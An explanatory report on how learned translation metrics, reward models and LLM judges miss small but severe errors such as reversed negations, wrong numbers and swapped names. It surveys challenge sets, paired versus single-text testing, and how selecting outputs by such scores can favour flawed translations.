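# Learned evaluators that miss small but severe errors such as negations and wrong numbers

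## What learned evaluators are and how a high average can hide a rare error

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or judges text, usually text written by another program. Developers use these models to rank translation systems and to pick the best of several chatbot answers, and some use them to check work that no person will read through. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the task for the yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!". An evaluator can give the translation a score (the paper shows 25%, a made-up figure to illustrate the format), mark the faulty words, or correct them to "We don't speak Italian."

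The bad translation is fluent English and keeps the negation, but it gets the speaker and the language wrong. Nobody would miss that in a sentence this short. If the same language swap appeared in a long and otherwise good paragraph, the wrong word would be a tiny part of what the evaluator weighs, but it would be just as harmful to a reader who needs to know which interpreter to call.

### Three kinds of evaluator

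Neural metrics come from machine translation. COMET-22, a standard one, takes in the source (the original text), the candidate translation and a reference (a translation that counts as correct). It turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes meaning, and computes a single score from them. Its developers trained it on human ratings of translations from earlier WMT campaigns. A related metric, COMETKiwi, compares the candidate with the source alone, an approach called quality estimation. A translation business needs this version because it has no reference for a text it has just translated. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) lists the uses of quality estimation as deciding which translations go to a human editor, cleaning training data, and comparing prompts and models.

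A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers where someone picked the one they preferred, pushing the score of the chosen answer above the score of the other. They then use the scores to train a language model towards higher-scoring answers, or for best-of-n selection, where a model drafts several answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) points out that LLM judges are also used for best-of-n selection.

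An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt that tells it to score a text, compare two texts or find faults. It needs no special training, and its input is whatever the prompt contains. For example, TransRubric, which Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) released with the *Hy-MT3* translation models, gives the judge the source, the candidate translation, the translation instructions and sometimes a reference. The judge lists each problem with its type and severity, then gives a score from 0 to 100. The kinds of learned evaluator overlap, since several recent neural metrics are also language models, fine-tuned to output a score.

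Word-overlap scores predate learned evaluators and are still in use. BLEU counts how many short runs of words in the candidate also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity. chrF does the same with runs of characters. Neither takes meaning into account. Suppose a 20-word candidate matches its reference except for one word in the middle. It keeps 19 of 20 single words, 17 of 19 word pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 runs of four, and BLEU, the geometric mean of those four fractions, is about 0.86. The score is the same whether the change turned "large" into "big" or "not" into "now". Learned evaluators should do better, because training can teach them that the second change matters more.

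### Small severe errors

This report covers errors that change little of the wording but greatly change the meaning or the consequences. Translation researchers call them critical errors. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) uses a prompt that counts a translation as critically wrong if it flips a negation, gets a number, date or unit wrong, changes a name, or introduces or removes a health or safety risk. Style, punctuation and harmless rewording do not count. *How Small Can You Go?* (2025) makes the same distinction, counting mistakes that alter meaning.

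Some of these errors are commissions, which add or alter content, and others are omissions, which leave out content that should be there. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard error typology for translation, which defines an addition as content that the source lacks and an omission as source content that the translation lacks. The distinction matters for an evaluator because an altered dose appears in the text as a wrong figure, while a missing allergy warning leaves no text to check.

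How much text an error changes, how often it occurs and how much harm it does are separate questions. In radiology reports, the amount of text changed can be a poor guide to the harm. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that puts a tumour at 4 cm when it measures 8 cm, which can lead to entirely different treatment. It also compares harmful and harmless rewrites. Changing "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) to "Pneumothorax is present" reverses a diagnosis with only a few words. No clinician would care about changing a breathing tube's reported position from 1 cm to 0.9 cm above the fork of the windpipe, although that also changes a number. Rewriting "left retrocardiac opacity" as "opacity behind the heart on the left side" changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

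It is harder to establish how often these small but severe errors occur. Translation errors in general are common. The Hunyuan team analysed 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56.0% of them and an omission or addition in 21.2%. The new model cut omissions and additions by 74%, which would leave them in about one output in eighteen. But a language model made these counts, and they include trivial mistranslations as well as dangerous ones. They don't measure how often a translation system drops a "not".

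### A correlation of 0.96 with every severe error missed

People mostly judge evaluators by their average agreement with human ratings. At WMT, annotators score a large sample of translations, and the organisers compute how closely each evaluator's scores match the annotators' scores. One measure is Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion. Another is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the evaluator gives a higher score to whichever of two translations of the same source people preferred. The organisers also measure agreement on whole translation systems.

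By this standard, the results for learned evaluators have varied from year to year. In 2025, when the organisers picked long and difficult texts, chrF and two embedding-similarity scores agreed with people on individual segments better than any LLM judge did, and the judges led only in ranking whole systems. In the 2026 results, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces, a prompted Gemini 3.6 Flash beat chrF and COMET-22 at both tasks. It scored 0.736 on individual segments, against 0.601 for chrF and 0.610 for COMET-22, and 0.924 in ranking systems, against 0.890 and 0.862.

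All of these are averages over whatever errors the translations happened to contain. Moghe and colleagues object that averages over large test sets give no insight into how a metric performs on different types of error. A toy calculation gives an idea of how much such an average could hide.

Suppose that the ordinary quality of a set of texts, Q, varies with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 1% of the texts, chosen independently of Q, contain a severe error that costs 3 points. The true score is then T = Q − 3E, where E is 1 for a text with the error and 0 otherwise. Now take an evaluator that measures Q perfectly and never sees the error at all, so that its score is simply Q. The covariance of Q and T is 1, because E is independent of Q. The variance of T is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 9, or 1.089. The correlation between the evaluator and the truth is therefore

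1/√(1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 9) ≈ 0.96.

Most people would accept an evaluator with that number. Pairwise accuracy also hides the fact that this evaluator never detects the severe error. When two texts are drawn at random, it still puts them in the right order about 99% of the time, because only one draw in fifty contains exactly one flawed text.

The example assumes that errors fall on good and bad texts alike and are equally severe, that the evaluator is otherwise perfect, and that human scores drop by the full 3 points for each error. The last assumption is probably the least safe. If the human raters also overlook the errors, their scores don't reflect them and the correlation rises to 1. Li and colleagues show that six radiologists who counted errors in the same reports did not agree closely. For clinically significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12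 to 0.55, depending on the type of error and the set of reports. Li and colleagues conclude that a high correlation with such counts cannot establish that a metric is reliable.

Correlation does not hide every error. How far it drops depends on the error's frequency and the square of the points it deducts. If the error deducted 10 points instead of 3, the correlation would drop to 0.71, which is low enough to be noticed, and if one text in ten had the 3-point error, it would be 0.74. Pearson correlation is known for this sensitivity to outliers, which is one reason the WMT organisers prefer rankings. Correlation therefore hides errors that are rare and that the scoring scheme treats as moderately bad, and human schemes tend to cap the deduction for a single error. The drop is even harder to see with a realistic evaluator. One that correlates at 0.70 with ordinary quality would score 0.67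 with the errors included, and a test set of 460 segments, the size of the English–German set that Garland and Berger work with, would have only four or five flawed texts.

An average can also make an evaluator look better than it is even without rare errors. Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts and found a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Most of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

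### Testing with pairs, and testing one text at a time

When an error is too rare to show up in an average, researchers can test for it by copying a correct text, inserting the error in the copy and having the evaluator score both. Two texts that differ only in the error under test form a minimal pair, and a collection of items built to test for chosen errors is a challenge set. WMT (2026) runs a round in which outside teams build such sets to make the competing evaluators fail. For translation, an item consists of a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. Moghe and colleagues include many items that are not minimal pairs because the "good" translation has faults of its own. These items are closer to real output, but a difference in score could have more than one cause.

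Results are usually summarized as paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the flawed text scores below the correct version. If ties count as half, chance is 50%. The evaluator in the toy example always gives both versions the same score, so its paired accuracy is exactly 50%. This clearly shows a failure that its correlation of 0.96 hid.

A judge's measured accuracy can depend on how ties are counted. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can tell a chatbot answer that uses a person's history properly from a matched answer that does not. When the judges scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, they scored the right one higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied on 35.9%, and scored the wrong one higher in only about 1%. Their accuracy is therefore 63% if a tie counts as a failure and 81% if it counts as half a success.

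Paired accuracy measures how well an evaluator tells a flawed text from its correct twin, but in practice a hospital or a translation agency has only one text and wants to know whether to trust it. The relevant figures are then the detection rate, which is the share of flawed texts that the evaluator flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound texts that it flags. An evaluator that gives only scores needs a threshold below which a text counts as flagged. Raising the threshold raises both rates. Garland and Berger recommend plotting one rate against the other for every threshold and taking the area under the curve. That area equals the chance that a random flawed text scores below a random sound one, so guessing gives an area of 0.5.

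An evaluator that seems to agree with people can still have very different rates of missed errors and false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested whether LLM judges recognise human rights violations in chatbot responses. The judges matched human labels fairly consistently, but three of the four missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, one of them by about twenty to one under one prompt. The fourth erred more often in the other direction.

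To show how much paired success can differ from single-text success, we assume that the toy evaluator detects the severe error and deducts some points for it. We set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of sound texts.

| Points taken off for the error (true cost: 3) | Correlation with true score | Paired accuracy | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 50% | 5% |
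| 0.1 | 0.96 | 100% | 6% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 100% | 26% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 100% | 91% |

An evaluator that deducts only a tenth of a point for an error will still rank every pair correctly when the two texts are otherwise identical. The same evaluator is nearly useless on single texts, because a tenth of a point is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in scores between texts.

Real judges behave somewhat like this. When the judges in *PersEvalBench* saw both answers together, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Scoring the answers separately had told them apart in only 63.0% of the same pairs. Landesberg found a similar jump on ordinary chatbot answers, from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting ties as half correct. *RankJudge* (2026) measures how many points judges deduct for a flaw in conversations scored from 1 to 10. On average, the strongest judge scored the good conversation more than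 4 points above its flawed partner, while the weakest three scored it less than 1 point above. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tests judges that read images as well as text, finds that judges scoring a single answer often mention the error in their explanation but don't lower the score for it, so the score alone doesn't show that they found it.

References raise a milder version of the same problem, because an evaluator that can compare a translation with a correct one has something close to the twin. Its results are little evidence of how well it would check a fresh translation against the source. In the single-text task that WMT (2026) introduced this year, competitors must say whether each translation is free of errors, without using references. The organisers expect one class to be much larger than the other, so they score with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It gives no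 credit for always returning the same answer, whereas always answering "sound" would be 99% accurate if 1% of the texts were flawed.

The share of an evaluator's flags that are correct also depends on the proportion of flawed texts. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a set of English–German translations with planted errors in names, numbers and negations, has 500 flawed items and 500 sound ones for evaluation. On a set with this balance, 95% of the flags from the evaluator in the last row of the table would be correct. In a set of 10,000 texts of which 100 are flawed, the same evaluator would flag 91 of the flawed texts and 495 sound ones, so about one flag in six would be correct.

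## Contrastive tests of translation metrics

Since 2021, WMT has tested translation metrics on pairs of translations, one correct and one incorrect. Each pair comes with its source sentence and a reference translation, but metrics that don't use references are given only the source. A metric passes an item if it scores the correct translation higher, by any margin.

The easiest way to make an item is to take two references for the same sentence, or two copies of one reference, and put an error into one of them. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) describe this method in *ACES*, along with more elaborate ones for particular errors. To make an omission, they delete a phrase from the source, run both the full and the shortened sentence through a translation program, and keep the pair only if the short translation is the long one with some words cut out. In one example, the full translation suggests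 castle visits, a cruise to cities on the Danube and a boat ride along the Erie Canal, while the short one omits the Danube. The short translation is therefore incorrect for the full source. To make an addition, they use the shortened sentence as the source and cut the same phrase from the reference. The full translation is now wrong because it mentions cities that the source does not.

The usual summary of the results is a Kendall-like score. If C is the number of items where the good translation scores higher and D the number where the incorrect one does, then

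τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A metric that orders 40 of 50 items correctly and 10 wrongly scores (40 − 10)/50 = 0.60. Without ties, this score equals twice the paired accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy becomes 0.60, random guessing scores 0 on average, and a metric that always ranks the wrong translation higher scores −1.

The score again depends on how ties are counted. If the metric orders 40 items correctly and 4 wrongly, and gives equal scores on the other 6, τ is 0.82 when ties are left out and 0.60 when they count as wrong orderings. Under the stricter rule, a metric that gives every pair equal scores would get −1, the same as one that orders every pair wrongly. A negative score can therefore result from a coarse scale rather than a tendency to score erroneous translations higher.

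### Negation and numbers in the early tests

Before these test sets existed, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) found in *It's not a Non-Issue* that automatic metrics match human ratings less closely on sentences that contain a negation. This result comes from ordinary translations and has several possible explanations. The metrics may fail to penalize lost negations, but sentences with a negation may also be harder to translate and harder for people to rate. Separating these explanations requires pairs of translations that differ only in the negation.

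Freitag and colleagues built such pairs for the WMT 2021 metrics task. They replaced words with antonyms, dropped words, swapped numbers and removed punctuation, and also tested negation and sentiment polarity (whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable). Negation and polarity were hard for the metrics, but most of the neural ones had little trouble with swapped numbers.

Several larger or more specialised sets followed in 2022. DEMETR, by Karpinska and colleagues, has about 31,000 items translated into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of edit that its developers graded as minor, major or critical. Human annotators verified every item. Learned metrics did much better on it than word-overlap scores, but unevenly. COMET, for instance, was far more sensitive to a repeated word than to a change in a verb's aspect, such as "was writing" for "wrote". Moghe and colleagues observe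 that in DEMETR, as in their own data, performance varies greatly between kinds of error and often no metric is best overall.

The other sets from that year cover fewer languages. SMAUG and Huawei's HWTSC each have fewer than 1,000 items and test five phenomena, all critical errors. SMAUG covers Spanish into English and Portuguese in both directions. Its errors include wrong names, wrong numbers and reversed meanings, and its developers also used such edits as training data. HWTSC covers Chinese and English. A German–English set from the research centre DFKI has 19,347 items on more than 100 linguistic phenomena.

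The Huawei team's results don't fit the 2021 findings on negation very well. Metrics based on embeddings were relatively good at telling a negated sentence from an affirmative one, but bad at recognising synonyms. A metric that takes points off for both a lost "not" and a harmless synonym will still be hard to use on a single text, because a low score could mean either.

### What ACES added

ACES, the broadest of these sets, has 36,476 items in 146 language pairs and covers 68 phenomena. Moghe and colleagues used it to test 50 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions. Some items are simple, with characters or words added or missing. Others require knowledge of the world or of what a pronoun refers to. Amrhein and colleagues took most of the sentences from collections built for other purposes, partly so that the metrics would not have seen them in training. They kept the easy items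 because a new metric might fail where an old one succeeded.

The items on numbers and names are the most useful for testing small but severe errors. Amrhein and colleagues thought the 2021 number test was too easy because the two translations in each pair differed only in the number, so any metric that compares a translation with the reference would tend to rank them correctly. They had reason to suspect that such results were misleading, since Amrhein and Sennrich had used COMET to select among candidate translations and found wrong numbers and names in the ones selected. Amrhein and colleagues therefore gave their test three levels of difficulty.

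In an invented example, the reference is "The patient took 15 mg on Monday", and we count how many of each translation's word pairs also occur in it, ignoring capitals.

| Level | Good translation | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Monday the patient took 15 mg (5 of 6) | On Monday the patient took 50 mg (3 of 6) |
| 2 | On Monday the patient took 15 mg (5 of 6) | The patient took 50 mg on Monday (4 of 6) |
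| 3 | Monday's dose for the patient was 15 mg (2 of 7) | The patient took 50 mg on Monday (4 of 6) |

The error is the same at all three levels. At the first, it is the only difference between the translations. At the second, the incorrect translation is the reference with one number changed, while the good one is a close paraphrase. At the third, the good translation gives the right dose in quite different words, and a metric that counts shared wording scores the translation with the wrong dose much higher.

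Performance fell more from the easiest level to the hardest for metrics that use a reference than for metrics that use only the source. The drop was expected for chrF, but it also appeared in neural metrics that use references, and Moghe and colleagues conclude that these still rely on surface overlap. Cases like those in the third level are not unusual in practice, because good translators reword freely and a translation system that has learned to write like the reference can still get a digit wrong.

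Other items in ACES work in a similar way. In one unit item, the correct translation converts 100 feet to 30.5 metres and the incorrect one has 100 metres. The incorrect version keeps the number from the reference, while the correct one has neither the number nor the unit. Other items test dates and times, or pair a synonym with an antonym. In all of these, the metric has to accept a large change in wording and reject a small one.

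ACES also tests whether a metric uses the source at all. In one item, the manager in the German source fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker. The English reference has only "the baker", which doesn't specify gender, and the two candidates have "the female baker" and "the male baker". Both differ equally from the reference, so only the German word can show which is right. Another group of items does the same with ambiguous words. In one, the source has "Brühe", which can only mean soup stock, the reference has "stock", and the candidates have "vegetable stock" and "penny stock".

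Moghe and colleagues found that most metrics tend to disregard the source. Some are designed to work without it, but others receive it and still seem to make little use of it, presumably because the reference was nearly always enough to predict the human ratings they were trained on. This matters for small severe errors because only the source can correct a misleading reference.

No metric was best on every kind of error. The set's overall score gives more weight to the more serious categories, but Moghe and colleagues advise against choosing a metric by this score alone and suggest combining metrics with different strengths. They also tested large language models from three families as judges. These did worse than word-overlap scores, and without a reference their scores were negative in every category. That result is out of date because it concerns models from 2023. By 2026, a prompted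 language model with no reference agreed with human raters better than chrF did, according to the WMT26 figures in *Hy-MT3*. The same comparison on ACES items would be useful, since average agreement can rise a lot without any change in how a judge handles a wrong dose.

### The right order for a small deduction

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, November 2026) tests how much current metrics lower their scores when the meaning is reversed. It leaves the translation unchanged and puts the error into the reference. The test uses 705 English segments with translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and GPT-5.5 added or removed the negation on the main verb of each reference. For a metric that compares the two texts, this creates the same kind of mismatch as a "not" missing from the translation, so the score should normally be lower with the damaged reference than with the clean one.

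Across the five metrics that use a reference, the damaged reference gave the higher score in only 2% to 7% of segments, which agrees with the Huawei result. But chrF, which compares character sequences and doesn't model meaning, failed in 6% of segments, while xCOMET, a large neural metric trained on human judgments, failed in 7%. chrF did as well as xCOMET because almost any edit to the reference makes it match the translation less closely. Ranking such pairs correctly is therefore weak evidence that a metric has represented the negation at all.

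The size of the deduction is more informative. Kim and colleagues also damaged references in other ways, including typing errors that leave the meaning intact and an extra sentence from elsewhere in the document. The average fall in score was as follows. (Each metric has its own scale, so only comparisons along a row make sense.)

| Metric | Typing errors | Extra sentence | Reversed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
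| chrF | 19.7 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| UniTE | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

MetricX deducted about seven times as much for typing errors as for a reversed negation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the typing errors affected between 30% and 90% of the reference and the negation only a word or two. Even at the lowest level of typing errors, however, MetricX deducted 6.2, about five times its deduction for the negation. UniTE, an older neural metric, came closest to treating the two alike, but none of these metrics penalized the negation more, although it would matter more to a patient reading a leaflet.

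The same test had a more dramatic result for names. When GPT-5.5 swapped names in the reference, chrF gave the damaged reference the higher score in 98% of segments, by 43 points on average. Xcomet and MetricX did so in 27% and 23%. Kim and colleagues conclude that all metrics share a blind spot for names, but the test probably doesn't show this. Changing a name cannot by itself bring a reference 43 points closer to a fixed translation on a 100-point scale, so the rest of the wording must have moved closer too. The gain was also largest where the fewest names had changed, which would fit a damaged reference that was otherwise almost a copy of the translation. If so, the test resembles the hard items in ACES, where a wrong name should lower the score but matching words raise it. Xcomet and MetricX's failure rate of about one in four is still poor under those conditions, but it does not measure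 how metrics respond to a changed name alone.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compares errors with harmless changes, which is closer to what a user needs. It has 1,031 pairs with an error and 334 with a harmless change, such as Chinese characters in brackets after a person's name. Scholars of Classical Chinese chose the error types after reviewing translations of 150 difficult passages. The error types include a wrong title (for example, a duke who becomes a king), a wrong tense, a wrong pronoun and a missing subject.

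No metric reliably caught wrong titles or tenses. Quinjica and colleagues also say that some metrics scored the flawed version above the original, but their figures may not support this. They rescaled the score changes so that each metric's average change is zero, so a negative figure could just mean a smaller deduction than usual. Figures for the same metric can still be compared with each other. COMET's were −0.50 for a wrong title and −0.49 for the harmless characters in brackets, so turning a duke into a king affected its score about as much as adding a gloss. GEMBA, which prompts a GPT model to score the translation, separated the two better without a reference, at −0.20 and −0.69. MetricX was best overall and reacted strongly to wrong pronouns, with a figure of 1.13 with the reference and 1.06 with only the source. This suggests that a metric can detect some small errors without a reference.

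Learned metrics can even miss that a text is in the wrong language. MetricX lowered its score unusually little when the "English" translation was in modern Chinese, and in tests by Kim and colleagues, both MetricX and xCOMET were more tolerant than chrF of a reference in the wrong language. This is probably because their multilingual training teaches them to give similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

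### WMT in 2025 and 2026

Some recent challenge sets cover problems other than small errors. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tests metrics on low-quality translations, empty outputs and text in the wrong language or a mixture of languages. WMT's *Task description* for 2026 still gives ACES as an example of what teams could build. WMT returned the scored challenge sets to their makers on 3 August, and papers were due just four days later, on 7 August.

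The main WMT26 results, which are averages over ordinary translations, rank the metrics differently from the paired tests. In the figures that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, xCOMET-XXL scored 0.540 for agreement with people on individual segments and COMETKiwi scored 0.426, both well below chrF. Yet chrF is the metric most likely to score a free paraphrase wrongly. A developer would choose a different metric based on average agreement than based on the hard number items in ACES.

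According to *In the Blind* (2026), the human annotators for WMT26 marked 561,481 stretches of text as errors in the output of 48 systems, grading 49.1% as major and the rest as minor. They did not record what kind of error each one was, so anyone who wants to test metrics on natural examples of lost negations or wrong numbers would have to go through the text again to find them.

The references have changed as well. For 2026 the organisers planned to make them by editing machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. This may be no worse than the old practice. Kim and colleagues found that annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of segments in the human references from 2022 to 2024, depending on the language pair. A metric that relies on the reference will sometimes penalise a correct name because the reference has the wrong one.

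### Marking the error instead of scoring the text

An editor cannot tell from a score of 83 where a translation is wrong. Moghe and colleagues therefore recommend metrics that mark and label errors, and they extended ACES into SPAN-ACES, which records where the error is in each incorrect translation. The best system they tested reached an F1 of 26.9 out of 100.

F1 combines precision (the share of the text marked by the system that is really an error) with recall (the share of the erroneous text that it marked). The WMT25 organisers measured both in characters. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, report that the best systems at WMT25, all based on language models, reached F1 scores of 9% to 13%, against 47% for human annotators. Lavie and colleagues describe balancing precision and recall as a persistent difficulty.

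These low scores do not mean that the systems missed nine errors out of ten, because F1 also falls when a system marks too much text. Suppose an annotator marks a wrong dose of 5 characters, and the system marks the whole 60-character sentence around it. Recall is 100%, but precision is 5/60, so F1 is only 15%, even though an editor checking the marked sentence would have found the error. Conversely, a system could reach a respectable F1 by accurately marking long clumsy passages while missing every wrong digit, because a digit is only one character.

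Almaghout and colleagues asked four language models for the wording of each error and its position in the text. At least 80% of the positions did not match the wording, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. An evaluation that relied on the positions would badly underrate what the models had found.

After that correction, the gap between models and people was smaller, at least on the WMT23 translations from English to German and Chinese to English. Character-level F1 was 0.43 between one human annotator and another, and 0.27 to 0.39 for the models. On major errors the models came close to people, with the best two at 0.43 against 0.45. They found minor errors much harder (0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33). Omissions were also harder, with people at 0.36, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.30, and the other three models at 0.15 or less. All four models now have stronger successors, so these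 scores are not an upper limit for LLM judges. They do suggest that LLM judges find severe errors more easily than minor ones, which the scores from older metrics gave little reason to expect.

Two people who mark the same translation agree on less than half of what they mark, so a low F1 partly reflects disagreement between annotators. A planted error avoids this problem because its position is known in advance.

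### Why the studies disagree

Planted errors can be mislabeled, because changing a word sometimes leaves an acceptable translation. When two specialists vetted the edits for Classical Chinese, they agreed on 67% of them, and Quinjica and colleagues kept only the pairs that clearly showed the intended error. The edits in REBEAL were more clear-cut, since people preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time. But Kim and colleagues concede that a language model's edits may have a distinctive style, and a metric could react to that style.

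Planted errors also leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Kim and colleagues estimate that their seven types account for a median of 37.6% of the errors that annotators marked in references. Many of the serious errors outside those types are mistranslations that fit no narrower description. Challenge sets also don't measure how often each kind of error occurs in real translations, so a metric's failure on every item about currency conversion may matter a great deal to a bank but not to a novelist.

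The 2021 tests changed only a number, and most neural metrics passed. ACES also changed the wording, and metrics that rely on the reference got worse as the wording of the good translation moved further from the reference. Both results can be true of the same metric, so the studies' findings on numbers are mostly compatible. The ACES result is the relevant one for choosing between several independent translations, because those translations will differ in many ways besides the number.

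The results on negation are harder to reconcile because the studies tested different things and the metrics changed between them. The 2020 finding is about agreement with people on natural sentences, the 2021 tests included sentiment as well as grammatical negation, and the Huawei set covered whole sentences turned from affirmative to negative in two languages. The REBEAL figures suggest that a metric's rating can also depend on whether a study counts correct orderings or measures deductions. It would help to grade negation items like the number items in ACES, with the good translation in increasingly different words, and to report the size of each deduction next to the deduction for a harmless paraphrase.

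## Choosing or training outputs by an evaluator's score

A developer can have a translation system produce many translations of one sentence and use an evaluator to choose among them. This is a harder test of the evaluator than scoring finished translations. Suppose that each of ten candidates has a one in five chance of containing a wrong number, whatever its other merits. An evaluator that deducts nothing for wrong numbers will choose a candidate with one 20% of the time. An evaluator that deducts heavily will choose one only when all ten candidates have wrong numbers, about once in ten million sentences. If the two evaluators scored ordinary translations with very few wrong numbers, their results would look almost the same.

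Selection can even raise the error rate above 20% if the flawed candidates happen to contain wording that the evaluator scores highly. Training a model on the evaluator's scores carries the same risk, because it makes whatever raises the score more frequent and doesn't discourage errors that leave the score unchanged.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation models usually produce their output by beam search, which builds several probable translations word by word and returns the most probable one it finds. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything else the model might have written. The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. If the true translation might be any of several texts, each with some probability, the best choice is the one with the lowest average loss across them. Nobody can list every possible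 translation, so in practice a program approximates this in four steps:

1. It samples a set of translations of the source x from the model, drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. It treats each sample both as a candidate, h, and as a stand-in for the reference, h′.
3. It scores every candidate against every stand-in with a metric, u.
4. It averages the scores for each candidate and returns the candidate with the highest average.

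With C for the set of candidates and S for the set of stand-ins (usually the same samples), the choice is

y* = argmax over h in C of (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, h′), summing over all h′ in S.

Take a German sentence about a bridge that closed in 1970, and three sampled translations:

- A: "The bridge closed in 1970 after a flood."
- B: "The bridge was shut in 1970 after heavy flooding."
- C: "The bridge was closed in 1980 after flooding."

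C has the wrong year, but its wording lies between the other two. A metric that ignores digits might give these scores, invented for the example:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The program returns C, although two of the three samples have the right year. If the metric deducted d points whenever the years differ, A's average would fall by d/3 and C's by 2d/3, because A disagrees with one stand-in and C with two. C would still win unless d were more than 0.1. With a deduction of 0.05, the metric would therefore order every minimal pair correctly, but the program would still return "1980".

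### Wrong numbers in COMET's choices

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this method to look for blind spots in COMET. They trained one model to translate from German to English and another for the reverse direction, and drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. They then chose among the samples using BLEU, chrF++ (a version of chrF that also counts words) and two COMET models, one from 2020 trained on overall quality ratings and one from 2021 trained on scores derived from experts' error annotations. For a German sentence about a musician named Green leaving a band in 1970, the translation chosen with chrF++ had the right year, but the one chosen with COMET had 1980.

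A program flagged numbers that did not match the source, and the researchers checked the flagged cases by hand, because "3 pm" can correctly become "15:00". As a share of all numbers in the source or the translation, the genuine errors were:

| Metric used to choose | Genuine number errors |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 | 16.6% |

In the automatic count, plain beam search got more numbers right than choosing by any of the four scores did. The pool of random samples contains errors that beam search would mostly have avoided, and COMET removed fewer of them than the word-overlap scores did. Results for people's names were more mixed. For translation into German, both COMET models did clearly worse than BLEU and chrF++, but for translation into English, the 2020 model was level with BLEU.

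The 16.6% partly reflects how MBR decoding uses the metric. Each candidate is compared with other samples, many of them poor, and COMET was not trained for this. Amrhein and Sennrich also had each metric choose the sample closest to two human translations. The 2021 model's F1 for matching numbers then rose from 82 to 91 into English, slightly above BLEU, and from 77 to 86 into German, where BLEU had 92. Much of the model's failure was therefore specific to MBR decoding, but it remained weaker than BLEU on numbers in German even with good references.

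A second experiment measured how much each error costs. The researchers kept the 100 samples fixed as stand-ins, made one change to a human translation, and recorded how far its average score fell. For the 2020 COMET model, from German to English, the falls were:

| Changed item | One character replaced | Whole item replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Name | 0.056 | 0.122 |
| Other noun | 0.270 | 0.320 |

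Changing one letter of a noun lowered the evaluator's score eleven times as much as changing one digit. This comparison is slightly unfair because a changed letter usually produces a misspelling, while a changed digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole word avoids this problem, and a wrong noun still lowered the score five times as much as a wrong number. BLEU, which has a 100-point scale, fell more for a changed digit (1.78 points) than for a changed letter in a noun (1.19 points).

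These figures also explain why COMET had done well in the WMT 2021 tests, where it mostly scored a correct translation above a copy with swapped numbers. When nothing else differs, a deduction of 0.024 is enough to rank the correct translation higher. But the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so among 100 differently worded samples, a wrong digit affects the score less than ordinary differences in wording do.

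Amrhein and Sennrich tested one language pair and one family of metrics, using a translation model that was not the best available even at the time, and they drew no conclusions about other metrics. They noticed that some of the translations COMET chose reversed the meaning of the source, but they did not count them, so the study gives no error rate for negation. Retraining COMET on deliberately inserted errors reduced the weakness but did not eliminate it.

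### Selection with newer evaluators

Later metrics seem to do well on isolated pairs. In an English–Greek test in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), COMETKiwi scored the correct translation higher in 99.3% of negation pairs and 98.7% of name pairs, but in only 72% of pairs with a wrong date or time. Its median margin across the whole test was about 0.044. Whether a margin of that size would still matter when choosing from a varied pool depends on how much the other candidates' scores differ, which a test on pairs does not measure.

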